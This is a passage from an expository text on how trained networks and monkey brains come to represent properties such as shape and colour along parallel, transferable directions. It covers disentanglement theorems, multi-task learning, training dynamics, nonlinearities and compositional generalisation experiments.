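In a transfer test, the test conditions are usually new to the probe but not to the network. In the study by Bernardi and colleagues, for example, the monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times. The researchers acknowledge this and assume that conditions new to the decoder are a good proxy for conditions new to the animal, provided the animal's new conditions are not too different from familiar ones. They also point out that an animal could solve the task without any abstract code for context, by using a huge table of possible sequences of trials. Success on the task therefore does not show that such a code exists, and even if a decoder finds one, the animal may not depend on it to succeed.

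The choice of conditions matters just as much for a network. Shape could have the same direction for red and blue objects but a different one for green objects, or for squares drawn in dotted lines. A high score on red and blue objects doesn't show whether the probe works in these other cases. A low score is also ambiguous, because the probe may have the right direction but the wrong threshold.

For general terms, researchers can hold out instances instead of conditions. For example, they could train a probe for "in Europe" on France and Japan and test it on Spain and Brazil. If the probe works for Spain but fails for Iceland, it has missed an instance, much as a dictionary element does under feature absorption. But no test set contains every country in every kind of sentence. To expect transfer in untested cases, researchers need a reason to think that training tends to produce parallel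 directions. Recent mathematical theory, with tests on the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, attempts to provide one.

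## What mathematical theory predicts

Whether a network develops parallel directions depends partly on what it learns from. Theorists have proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which properties a network separates, and that training on several tasks often can. A recent theory predicts how parallel the directions become during training.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Many researchers hoped that a network could learn to separate properties from many images alone. They assumed that a few independent properties, such as size, brightness and position, produce the images, and that an algorithm could work backwards from the images to the properties. They call a representation *disentangled* if, roughly, changing one property changes only one number in the representation. This is stricter than requiring each property to have its own direction, since the code that spreads colour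 and shape over both neurons would not count as disentangled.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary data. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent properties, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible transformations $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

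$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, every new number depends on every old property.

The proof constructs such a transformation:

1. Replace each property's value with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Mix these values with a rotation or reflection whose matrix contains no zeros. Independent standard normal values form a round cloud, so the mixed values are again independent and standard normal.
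4. Undo the second step and then the first.

For example, an object at the 84th percentile for both size and brightness has normal values of about (1, 1). If the mixing step divides their sum and difference by √2, the result is (1.41, 0), or the 92nd and 50th percentiles. Making the object brighter without changing its size would change both new numbers.

We could therefore describe the same images by size and brightness or by the two mixtures. Either way, the numbers are independent, have the same distributions and produce the same images equally often. An algorithm that is given only the images must return the same representation in both cases, so if it separates size from brightness, it does not separate the two mixtures.

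The four objects give a simpler version of the problem. If they are equally common, shape and colour are independent. But shape is also independent of whether the object is "a red square or a blue circle", and knowing both of these identifies the object just as well as knowing its shape and colour. The frequencies therefore give no reason to prefer colour to this odd alternative. This makes part of the old circularity argument precise by showing that examples alone do not determine the respect in which things are alike.

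The theorem doesn't rule out recovering the properties of real images. It assumes independent properties (although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones) and covers *arbitrary* ways of producing images from them. Real images may have more structure, and a method can succeed if its built-in assumptions match that structure. For instance, independent component analysis, a classical method, can recover independent sources from a linear mixture if the sources are not normally distributed. Locatello and colleagues also suggest using the order of frames in a video, knowledge of which images share a property, or interaction with the world.

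Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images, to test whether existing methods had suitable preferences. Each network compressed an image into ten numbers and rebuilt it from them, with a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers needed labels to tell good runs from bad ones. When they chose settings by one score on one set of images and then tested them with a different score on a different set, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen network only 54.9% of the time.

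They also found no reliable sign that higher disentanglement scores helped a later classifier learn from fewer examples. They advise caution about this result because the networks did not disentangle reliably. *Modularity*, one of the six scores, mostly did not correlate with the other five, and a longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the scores do not always measure the same notion of disentanglement.

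Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because they receive activations without labels. They are designed to favour few active elements. Under the theorem, this bias may be right, but their success depends on its being right. In the earlier example with ten colours and ten shapes, it led to the wrong dictionary.

Language models mostly learn from unlabelled text too, so if they separate properties, the reason must be the structure of text or how the networks learn. A network trained on labels can also use the information in those labels.

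### Training on several tasks at once

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proved that a network that optimally answers many yes-or-no questions about the same few properties must represent the properties themselves.

In this setting, an object has $D$ continuous properties, which form a vector $x^*$. The network receives only a series of noisy measurements of $x^*$, each passed through the same fixed transformation. This transformation can be as complicated as the one a camera performs, as long as no two different inputs give the same output. Question $i$ asks whether a weighted sum of the properties exceeds a threshold, $c_i \cdot x^* > b_i$, and the network outputs the probability that the answer is yes.

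The proof relies on the fact that such a probability reveals a distance. Let $\mu$ be the best estimate of $x^*$ from $t$ measurements with noise $\sigma$. If $c_i$ has length 1, the correct probability is

$$\hat{Y}_i = \Phi\left(\frac{c_i \cdot \mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 84% therefore means that the estimate lies one unit of uncertainty, $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$, beyond the boundary. With enough boundaries in different directions, the distances determine $\mu$.

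Two questions are enough to recover two properties, even if each question mixes them. Let size and brightness range from −0.5 to 0.5, and let the uncertainty be 0.2. The first question asks whether 0.6 × size + 0.8 × brightness is above zero, and the second asks whether 0.8 × size − 0.6 × brightness is above zero. If the network gives 84% and 69% as the probabilities of yes, the estimate is 0.2 beyond the first boundary and 0.1 beyond the second. Solving the two equations gives a size of 0.2 and a brightness of 0.1.

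The theorem requires at least as many questions as properties, and the questions must together cover every property. If every question were about size, the network could discard brightness. The theorem also requires noise. Without it, an optimal network would answer 100% to both questions above, and would give the same answers for an object with a size of 0.4 and a brightness of 0.2. The answers would show which side of each boundary the object is on, but not how far it is from the boundary.

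The theorem also implies that if the output function is S-shaped, like $\Phi$, the weighted sums just before it are roughly proportional to the distances, so a linear readout can recover the properties. It further implies that if the boundaries are random and far outnumber the properties, the directions of the properties become orthogonal. For imperfect networks with independent errors, the error in the recovered estimate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of questions, so four times as many questions would halve it.

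The theorem about unlabelled data doesn't apply here because the questions are linear in the true properties. The questions would be harder to answer for a network that stored a warped version of size and brightness. They still don't identify size and brightness as the right pair, because if both can be read linearly, so can any weighted sum of them.

The theorem guarantees that a linear readout of each property exists, but it does not guarantee cross-condition transfer. The earlier code with activations $(s, c, k\,s\,c)$ has these readouts for every value of $k$, including values at which transfer fails. A hidden layer may contain such a third activation without it affecting the output, so we need simulations to find out whether this happens in trained networks.

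Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on 20-step problems with two properties. With at least as many questions as properties, linear readouts of the hidden layer generalised to cases outside the training distribution. With more questions, the directions representing the properties also became orthogonal. In GPT-2-style transformers, these directions were orthogonal with the minimum number of questions or more. The results held when the inputs were correlated and when the networks learned the tasks in alternation.

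The paper argues that any training that makes a network competent at many tasks, including training to predict text, should have the same effect. This is plausible, but the experiments mainly used supervised learning, and it is hard to say what the properties and boundaries would be for a language model.

### Signal and interaction

The result about multiple tasks describes a perfect classifier, but real networks are trained for a finite time, and their directions are rarely exactly parallel. Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had earlier proved, under simplifying assumptions, that fully trained networks have a parallelism score of exactly 1. But in *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) trained a convolutional network on pictures of coloured solids, and its score rose and fell during training before levelling off well below 1. They propose a theory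 to explain this.

They too work with red and blue squares and circles. With $s$ and $c$ as before (1 for square or red, −1 for circle or blue), any representation of the four objects can be written as

$$r(s, c) = r_0 + s\,r_S + c\,r_C + s\,c\,r_{SC}$$

The step from circle to square is $2(r_S + r_{SC})$ for red objects and $2(r_S - r_{SC})$ for blue ones. The *signal*, $r_S$, is the part of the step that both colours share, and the *interaction*, $r_{SC}$, is the part that reverses with the colour. (Yang and colleagues also call the interaction "noise", although there is nothing random about it.) If the two are at right angles, the parallelism score for shape depends only on their relative size:

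$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|r_{SC}\|^2}{\|r_S\|^2}$$

For the code $(s, c, k\,s\,c)$, $\nu$ is $k^2$, which gives the same cosine as before.

The inputs and the training targets each have their own ratio, $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$. If the network must report shape and colour on separate outputs, $\nu_y$ is 0, because neither output depends on the combination. If it must give each of the four objects its own name, $\nu_y$ is 1.

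The basic model has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity: the input $x$ becomes $z = Wx$, and a readout turns $z$ into the output. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large readout weights. For this network, Yang and colleagues derive the score at the end of training:

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

If $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.16$, their product is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2, so the final score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. This lies between the inputs' score of 0.60 and the targets' score of 0.72.

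The earlier proofs are a special case of the law, since separate outputs for shape and colour make $\nu_y$ zero and the final score 1 regardless of the inputs. In this model, learning a separate name for each object instead makes the representation less abstract. With $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 1$, the score falls from 0.60 in the inputs to 0.33 in the hidden layer.

### From the score to errors on new objects

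Yang and colleagues also work out what the score means for a probe that learns shape from red objects and is then tested on blue ones. Its error rate is approximately

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\|u\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $u$ is the step from the average blue circle to the average blue square, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue objects along the probe's direction. With $\|u\|/2\sigma = 2$, the probe makes about 2% errors if $\alpha = 1$, 16% if $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50% if $\alpha = 0$. At the final score of 0.67 from the example above, it makes about 9%.

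The formula agrees with the simulated code. At $k = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\|u\|/2\sigma$ is about 2.24, so the formula gives an error rate of 9%, which matches the 91% accuracy in the earlier table.

The theory assumes that the probe's threshold lies halfway between the average blue square and the average blue circle. It therefore predicts how well the probe's *direction* transfers, and a researcher who reuses the threshold from the red objects could see many more errors.

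### Why near-perfect abstraction can be temporary

The final score says nothing about the route. Let $\lambda_S$ be the strength of the signal in the hidden layer, in proportion to $\|r_S\|^2$, and let $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_{SC}$ be the strengths of colour and of the interaction. Each of them grows separately during training, according to

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,\lambda^{x}\lambda^{y}}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}$$

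where $\lambda^x$ and $\lambda^y$ are the strengths of the same component in the inputs and the targets, and a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty on the readout.

While $\gamma\lambda$ is small, growth is exponential at a rate proportional to $\lambda^x\lambda^y$. If the signal has the higher rate, it quickly becomes much larger than the interaction, and the score approaches 1. Once the signal is strong, the network predicts shape well and has little error left to learn from. Growth then slows to the square root of time, and the interaction partly catches up until the ratio of the two settles at $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$. The score therefore rises above its final value and then falls back to it, provided it starts below that value and $\nu_x\nu_y$ is between 0 and 1.

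How far it overshoots depends on the initial weights. Solving the equations for the example with a final score of 0.67, and starting from the inputs' score of 0.60, gives these peaks:

| Initial strength of the signal ($\gamma\lambda_S$) | Highest score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Smaller initial weights give a longer exponential phase and a higher, longer-lasting peak. The time that the score spends near 1 grows with the logarithm of the inverse initial strength, so each tenfold reduction in initial strength adds about the same amount of time. Someone who stopped training during this period could reasonably conclude that the network had permanently reached perfect abstraction.

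This prediction rests on the model's weakest assumption, that the readout is always the best possible one for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues compared training under this assumption with ordinary training of both layers in a small simulation. Under the assumption, the score peaked early. The two versions differed at that stage but came close together later, so the law for the final score is more reliable than the account of the peak.

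The growth equation also predicts that training a network to report only shape does not make it discard colour. If no target depends on colour, $\lambda^y$ is zero for colour, so the colour component stays at the same strength while the shape component becomes much stronger.

### Depth

With more layers, the targets count for more. For a linear network with $L$ hidden layers whose strengths grow in step, the law for the last hidden layer is equivalent to

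$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{\,1/(L+1)}\;\nu_y^{\,L/(L+1)}$$

With one hidden layer, this reduces to the earlier square root. In the example with $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.16$, the final score rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.71 with six, and it can never exceed the targets' score of 0.72. Within a single network, the score moves gradually from the inputs' value towards the last layer's.

Depth helps only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the network has to learn a separate name for each object, the score falls from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.10 with six.

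### What nonlinearities do

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's weighted sum. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A layer of four neurons shows how this can undo a separation. Let them compute $s + c$, $s - c$, $-s + c$ and $-s - c$:

| Object | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
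| Blue square | (0, 2, −2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

Before ReLU, the step from circle to square is (2, 2, −2, −2) for both colours, so the score is 1. After ReLU, each neuron is active for only one object, so the score is 0.

Most layers are less extreme. Yang and colleagues analysed infinitely wide layers with normally distributed weighted sums, for ReLU, its "leaky" variants (which shrink negative values instead of removing them) and an S-shaped function called erf. They proved that each of these functions multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1, so none of them can make the directions more parallel. For a wide layer that receives shape and colour at equal strength and without interaction, the ReLU formula gives a drop in the score from 1 to 0.47.

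Networks still need nonlinearities, since without them they can compute only linear functions. A neuron that responds only to red squares is useful if red squares need special treatment.

The nonlinearity also changes what the network learns. With erf, the final score before the nonlinearity stays close to the linear law if the function is gently curved and the readout penalty is weak. With ReLU, the score depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. When shape and colour are equally strong and the network must report them separately, the linear law predicts a score of 1 for any inputs. With ReLU this holds only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1, meaning that the inputs depend on the combination no more than on shape itself. (With a leaky version that halves negative values, the limit is 9.) Far above the limit the score approaches −1, so a probe trained on red objects would systematically misclassify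 blue ones. Yang and colleagues think this explains an earlier finding by Alleman and colleagues that networks with the S-shaped function tanh often have more abstract representations than networks with ReLU.

### Tests on trained networks and monkeys

Yang and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions on networks that violate its assumptions. They first trained small ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, on pictures of coloured solids. Shape and colour each had two values, with 1,000 pictures per combination, while size, orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. Over 20 random starts, smaller initial weights led to a higher peak score in the last layer, and deeper networks had higher final scores. In a network with eight layers, the score rose from layer to layer. These results match the theory's predictions in direction,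 though not in exact values. The result for initial weights is especially helpful because it concerns the peak, where the simplified readout is least trustworthy.

To test the effect of nonlinearities, the researchers used two large pretrained transformers, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 E2B. Both use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The researchers chose a layer, replaced GELU in the block just before it with a function that passes every value through unchanged, then reran the model and measured the layer's representation.

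In DINOv3, with the same pictures of solids, the replacement improved the score for shape or left it unchanged in every layer. Even without the replacement, later layers had higher scores. For Gemma 4, the properties were 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. A high score means that the step from "man" to "hombre" is nearly parallel to the steps from other English words to their Spanish translations. The replacement raised the score for all 18 language pairs, and probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17. The average gain in accuracy was about one percentage point.

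The consistency of the effect is more impressive than its size. It supports the claim that the nonlinearity makes directions less parallel, even for a function and a kind of network that the proof does not cover. But in normal operation, the model never produces the improved representation. It may help researchers find a better probe direction, but it isn't evidence that Gemma 4 has or uses the more abstract version.

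The last test used existing recordings from macaques. The visual area V4 sends signals to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), so the result about depth suggests that IT should be more abstract than V4. Yang and colleagues sorted pictures by whether they showed something natural and whether it had limbs. Both properties had significantly higher scores in IT than in V4, and probes for them transferred better in IT. This agrees with the theory but supports it only weakly, because almost any account of vision in which later areas are more abstract would predict the same result.

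### How far the theory reaches

The exact results hold for linear networks or for infinitely wide networks with a single hidden layer, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that deep nonlinear networks are difficult to include. The restriction to two properties may matter less, because the proof by Wang and colleagues allowed any number of properties and its predictions did not depend on that number.

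The symmetry assumptions are more of a problem for general ideas. They require that all four combinations occur in equal numbers, and that the similarities between objects stay the same if we swap all squares with circles or all red things with blue ones. Real data seldom come close to meeting these conditions. Most photographs of apples, for example, show red or green ones. The theory also doesn't cover pairs in which one property implies the other. Everything in France is also in Europe, so the combination "in France but not in Europe" is always empty, and there is no second step to compare with the first.

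The score also depends on which pair of properties we choose. Suppose shape and colour are equally strong and there is no interaction, so that the score for shape across the two colours is 1. Now group the objects by whether they are "a red square or a blue circle" instead of by colour. The step from circle to square is $2(r_S + r_C)$ in one group and $2(r_S - r_C)$ in the other. These steps are at right angles, so the same layer now scores 0 for shape. The first grouping seems more natural only because we are interested in colour. For a language model trained on web text, it is unclear how anyone would choose the pairs or measure $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ for them, so for now the laws give definite numbers only where researchers have built the properties into the data.

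## Controlled training with known properties

Researchers who create their own images know the colour, shape and texture of every object in them. They can vary these properties independently and choose which one a network has to report. They can then measure how training changes the network's representation of the other properties.

### Training on one property

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with 100 pictures of each combination. They trained two kinds of convolutional network, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the pictures by one of the three properties. Then they trained linear probes to predict all three from the networks' upper layers.

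They also probed the networks before training, because even random weights preserve much of the information in a picture. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a probe could read colour perfectly. Probes were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but both results were above the 14% expected from guessing. In a second set of pictures, each showing a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, probes on the same untrained layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

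A probe result is easy to misread without this baseline. If a probe decodes shape with 60% accuracy from a network trained to report colour, the network may have learned nothing about shape. Training may even have removed some of the shape information that its initial random weights preserved.

That is roughly what happened. Training made the target property easier to read, unless a probe could already read it perfectly, and made the other properties harder to read than in the untrained network. Probes could still read those other properties better than chance, so the networks had only partly discarded them.

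The linear theory of Yang and colleagues also predicts that colour remains after training on shape alone, but at its original strength, whereas here the irrelevant properties declined. This may be because Hermann and Lampinen penalised large weights throughout the network, which shrinks any weight that does not help reduce the error, while Yang and colleagues penalised only the readout weights.

### Two properties that predict the same answer

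Hermann and Lampinen next made two properties redundant with each other. For example, every triangle in the training pictures might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could get every answer right using either shape or colour alone. They trained the probes on pictures in which the two properties varied independently.

The networks encoded the two properties unequally. When shape and colour were redundant, colour was almost perfectly readable and shape much less so. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was even harder to read than before training, although it predicted the answer perfectly. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was more readable. This is the same order as in the untrained networks.

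A small example shows why the untrained order might matter. Suppose the first activation is 2 for red and −2 for blue, and the second is 1 for square and −1 for circle. We train a readout from zero weights on only the red square (2, 1) and the blue circle (−2, −1), with targets of 1 and −1. Gradient descent gives the weights (0.4, 0.2). For a red circle, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the readout classifies it as a square. Because the colour activation was twice as large as the shape activation, colour determines the readout's answer whenever the two conflict.

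The order depends on the pictures, since networks trained on ordinary photographs often rely on texture rather than shape. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used a similar set of shapes, textures and colours, and reported that the factors in its title also influence what a network represents.

A network can also rely on an easier property over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. A linear readout could extract the easy property from one half of the list. The difficult property, in the other half, required an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two entries is 1. The difficult property matched the correct answer 90% of the time, but the network relied mainly on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time.

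In that situation, probes could hardly read the difficult property from the last hidden layer, and probes with a hidden layer of their own did only slightly better. But probes could read single entries of the list with about 80% accuracy, even entries from the half the network wasn't using. The network had kept some of the information needed to compute the property, but not the property itself. This is the closest a network came to discarding a property completely in these experiments, even though the property would have improved its answers.

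They also trained a network to report both the easy and the difficult property, then compared its overall representations with those of other networks by checking which inputs each network represented similarly. It closely resembled a network trained on the easy property alone, so this kind of comparison can miss a property that a network represents and uses.

### One set of dots and two questions

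Each visual network in these experiments had to output the same property throughout training, so encoding the other properties poorly did not hurt its performance. The selective attention of Berkeley's geometer is more demanding, because he may later need a property he ignores now.

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques on a task of this kind. The monkeys saw a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Both monkeys largely ignored the irrelevant property. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements.

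Most neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. The researchers therefore looked for a direction in the activity of the whole population for each of these, and found the following:

1. The cue shifts the population's activity to one of two regions, one for each question.
2. Motion pushes the activity along one direction and colour along another. The directions are much the same under both questions, and the pushes are only slightly weaker when the property is irrelevant.
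3. The activity also moves gradually along a *choice axis*, towards one answer or the other. Only the relevant property has much influence on this movement.

An obvious explanation would be that the brain filters out the irrelevant property before it reaches this area. But strong irrelevant motion pushed the activity further along the motion direction than moderate relevant motion did, while having almost no effect on the monkeys' choices. So at least for motion, the monkeys were selecting without discarding. (For colour, the evidence was clear in monkey A but ambiguous in monkey F.)

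To find out how this could work, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task. Every unit received the motion signal, the colour signal and the cue. The researchers specified only the correct output at the end of each trial, 1 or −1, and training determined how the network produced it. The trained network reproduced the main patterns in the recordings.

With no dots present, the network's activity could rest at any point along a line, called a *line attractor*, so its position on the line could store the evidence so far. A brief pulse of motion or colour pushed the activity off the line, and it then drifted back, but not necessarily to where it had started.

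Three numbers are enough to show the principle. Let $d$ be the position along the line, and let $m$ and $c$ be the current motion and colour signals. A pulse of motion adds (0.5, 1, 0) to $(d, m, c)$, and a pulse of colour adds (0.5, 0, 1). When the question is about motion, the numbers then change according to

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = 0.5\,m - 0.5\,c, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -m, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = -c$$

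Immediately after either pulse, $d$ is 0.5. After a motion pulse, $d$ continues to rise to 1 as $m$ fades. After a colour pulse, $d$ falls to 0 as $c$ fades. When the question is about colour, the signs of the two terms in the first equation are reversed, so only colour moves the decision.

The final value of $d$ is the dot product of the pulse and the vector (1, 0.5, −0.5), which Mante and colleagues call the *selection vector*. The irrelevant pulse is at right angles to this vector, so it has no lasting effect. In their network, the cue changes the selection vector by moving the activity to a different region of state space, where the same weights produce different dynamics because the units are nonlinear.

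A probe applied just after a pulse could read either property, whichever question the network was asked, and even the movement along the choice axis would look the same. The selection happens in how the activations change over time, so a single snapshot of them would not show it.

It is less certain that monkeys select in this way. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found that two kinds of model fitted the monkeys' neural responses equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with the question and one in which the question slightly altered the incoming signals. The finding that irrelevant information reaches the prefrontal cortex has held up better. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*,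 used a new method of analysis and again found that the area encodes both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

### Rich and lazy training

A network can also switch between questions by removing the irrelevant property, and whether it does can depend on its starting weights. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) compared people with small networks on tasks where context determined which property was relevant.

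The 32 participants decided whether to plant trees that varied in the density of their leaves and branches. Leaf density determined success in one context and branch density in the other, and the participants had to learn this from rewards and penalties. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 88%. In a simpler version of the task, the networks received an image of a blurred blob and a context cue, and had to classify the blob by its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other.

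With large random starting weights, the networks trained in the *lazy* regime. The hidden layer hardly changed, and most of the learning took place in the readout. A large random layer roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so the hidden layer still represented both horizontal and vertical position in both contexts. With very small starting weights, training had to build up the hidden layer. In this *rich* regime, the hidden layer mainly encoded the position that was relevant in each context.

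| | Lazy | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the starting weights | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| Training speed | Up to ten times faster | Slower |
| Directions that capture 95% of the variance | 9 | 6 |
| Directions needed to keep full accuracy | 8 | 3 |
| Irrelevant position | Kept | Strongly compressed |

The rich networks also tolerated more noise in their inputs. This is consistent with the compression, since noise in a property that the network barely represents has little effect on the readout.

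Two hidden neurons are enough to show how a network can compress a different property in each context. Let $x$ and $y$ be the blob's horizontal and vertical positions, each between −1 and 1. Let $q$ be 1 in the horizontal context and −1 in the vertical one, and let the neurons compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x + q), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(y - q)$$

For a blob at (0.4, −0.3), the activations are (1.4, 0) in the horizontal context and (0, 0.7) in the vertical one. In the horizontal context, moving the blob up or down changes neither activation. The layer discards vertical position while the cue is "horizontal" and recovers it from the input when the cue changes.

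Flesch and colleagues found this arrangement in the rich networks. Up to about 60% of the hidden neurons were active in only one of the two contexts, and these neurons typically received opposite weights from the two cues. Removing them reduced accuracy to about 70%, while removing the others did not reduce it, so the network was using the specialised neurons.

Large starting weights do not always lead to lazy training, because networks that started with them also reached the rich solution when the researchers added a penalty on large weights. The type of image may not matter much either. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* used pictures of trees and a network with two hidden layers. When the two tasks alternated during training, the first hidden layer again encoded the relevant properties along perpendicular directions. The second had a parallel arrangement,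 in which the two tasks shared a direction for the answer.

Brain scans of the participants showed a similar pattern. A linear classifier could read both the relevant and the irrelevant property from early visual cortex, but could reliably read only the relevant one from three frontal and parietal regions. The irrelevant property may still have been present in those regions. In one of them, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, its result had a p-value of 0.03, which missed the stricter threshold Flesch and colleagues used to account for running several tests. People whose activity in these regions matched the predicted pattern more closely also confused the two tasks less, but this is a correlation.

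Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed the recordings from Mante's monkey A and concluded that irrelevant information was largely compressed, which seems to contradict the original study. The difference is mostly one of timing. They looked at activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Earlier in the trial, they too found both properties. The monkey's brain seems to have let the irrelevant property in and then attenuated it, so whether it counts as discarded depends on the moment as well as on the layer or brain area. (In the original figures for this reanalysis, the labels for colour and motion were the wrong way round, as Flesch and colleagues later acknowledged in a correction.)

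### New combinations of familiar properties

If a network separates colour from shape, it should be able to handle combinations of the two that were not in its training data. Montero and colleagues tested this in 2021 with networks that compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild them. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) reports that, in these tests, representations with one number per property were easier to interpret and sometimes allowed later learning from fewer examples, but did not improve generalisation to new combinations.

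*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) widened the comparison to 17 methods and more than 2,000 networks, including networks trained directly on labels. In one kind of test, training might include small hearts and large squares, and the test would use large hearts and small squares. In another, a property took values outside the training range, such as large objects when training had included only small and medium ones. All the methods had difficulty. When a property was outside the training range, the networks tended to output a value inside it.

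But when only one property was out of range, the networks' answers about the others were still quite accurate. For example, a network could still identify an object's shape when its size was unfamiliar. This is some evidence that a network can separate properties without being able to extrapolate each one beyond the training examples.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out that many older tests excluded only one corner of the space of combinations from training, so a test object could match a training object in every relevant property but one. It also notes that Montero and colleagues studied a limited range of architectures. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) attributes the difficulty to properties that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. For instance, rotation changes the picture of a heart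 but not of a circle, so no single change to the picture corresponds to "rotated".

### How much variety a network needs

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of combinations systematically. Each of two properties has $n$ values, and each value occurs in training with $k$ values of the other property. With three colours, three shapes and $k = 2$, the training set could look like this:

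| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Training | Training | Test |
| Blue | Test | Training | Training |
| Green | Training | Test | Training |

They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to report both properties. With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, accuracy was close to 100% on the training combinations. On new combinations, accuracy for the digit in a set of coloured digits fell by about 78%. In every set of pictures, however, accuracy for at least one property fell by only 3% to 17%. One would expect this if the answer about a harder property partly follows an easier one, as in the experiments with redundant properties.

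With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. But this test used $k = 1$, so each colour occurred with only one shape, as in a training set of only red squares and blue circles. The failure is therefore evidence about the contents of the training set rather than a weakness of the networks.

More combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues distinguish three phases, with approximate boundaries:

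| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Network's accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most sets of pictures |

The researchers trained the probes on all combinations, including those the networks had never received. In the middle phase, these probes could decode both properties perfectly, while the network's own readout still failed on many new combinations. The representations became nearly *additive* only in the last phase, when the vector for an object was close to the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. An additive representation has no interaction, in Yang and colleagues' terms, so its directions are parallel.

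All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test combinations to decide which stage of training to evaluate. They also don't prove that additivity caused the improvement, because greater variety increased both additivity and accuracy, and could have improved accuracy in other ways.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect additivity to help, though. Uselis and colleagues proved that if a representation is exactly additive and its component vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier needs only two combinations per value to handle all the others. In the example with nine combinations, the vector for a red triangle follows from three familiar ones:

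$$h(\text{red triangle}) = h(\text{red circle}) + h(\text{blue triangle}) - h(\text{blue circle})$$

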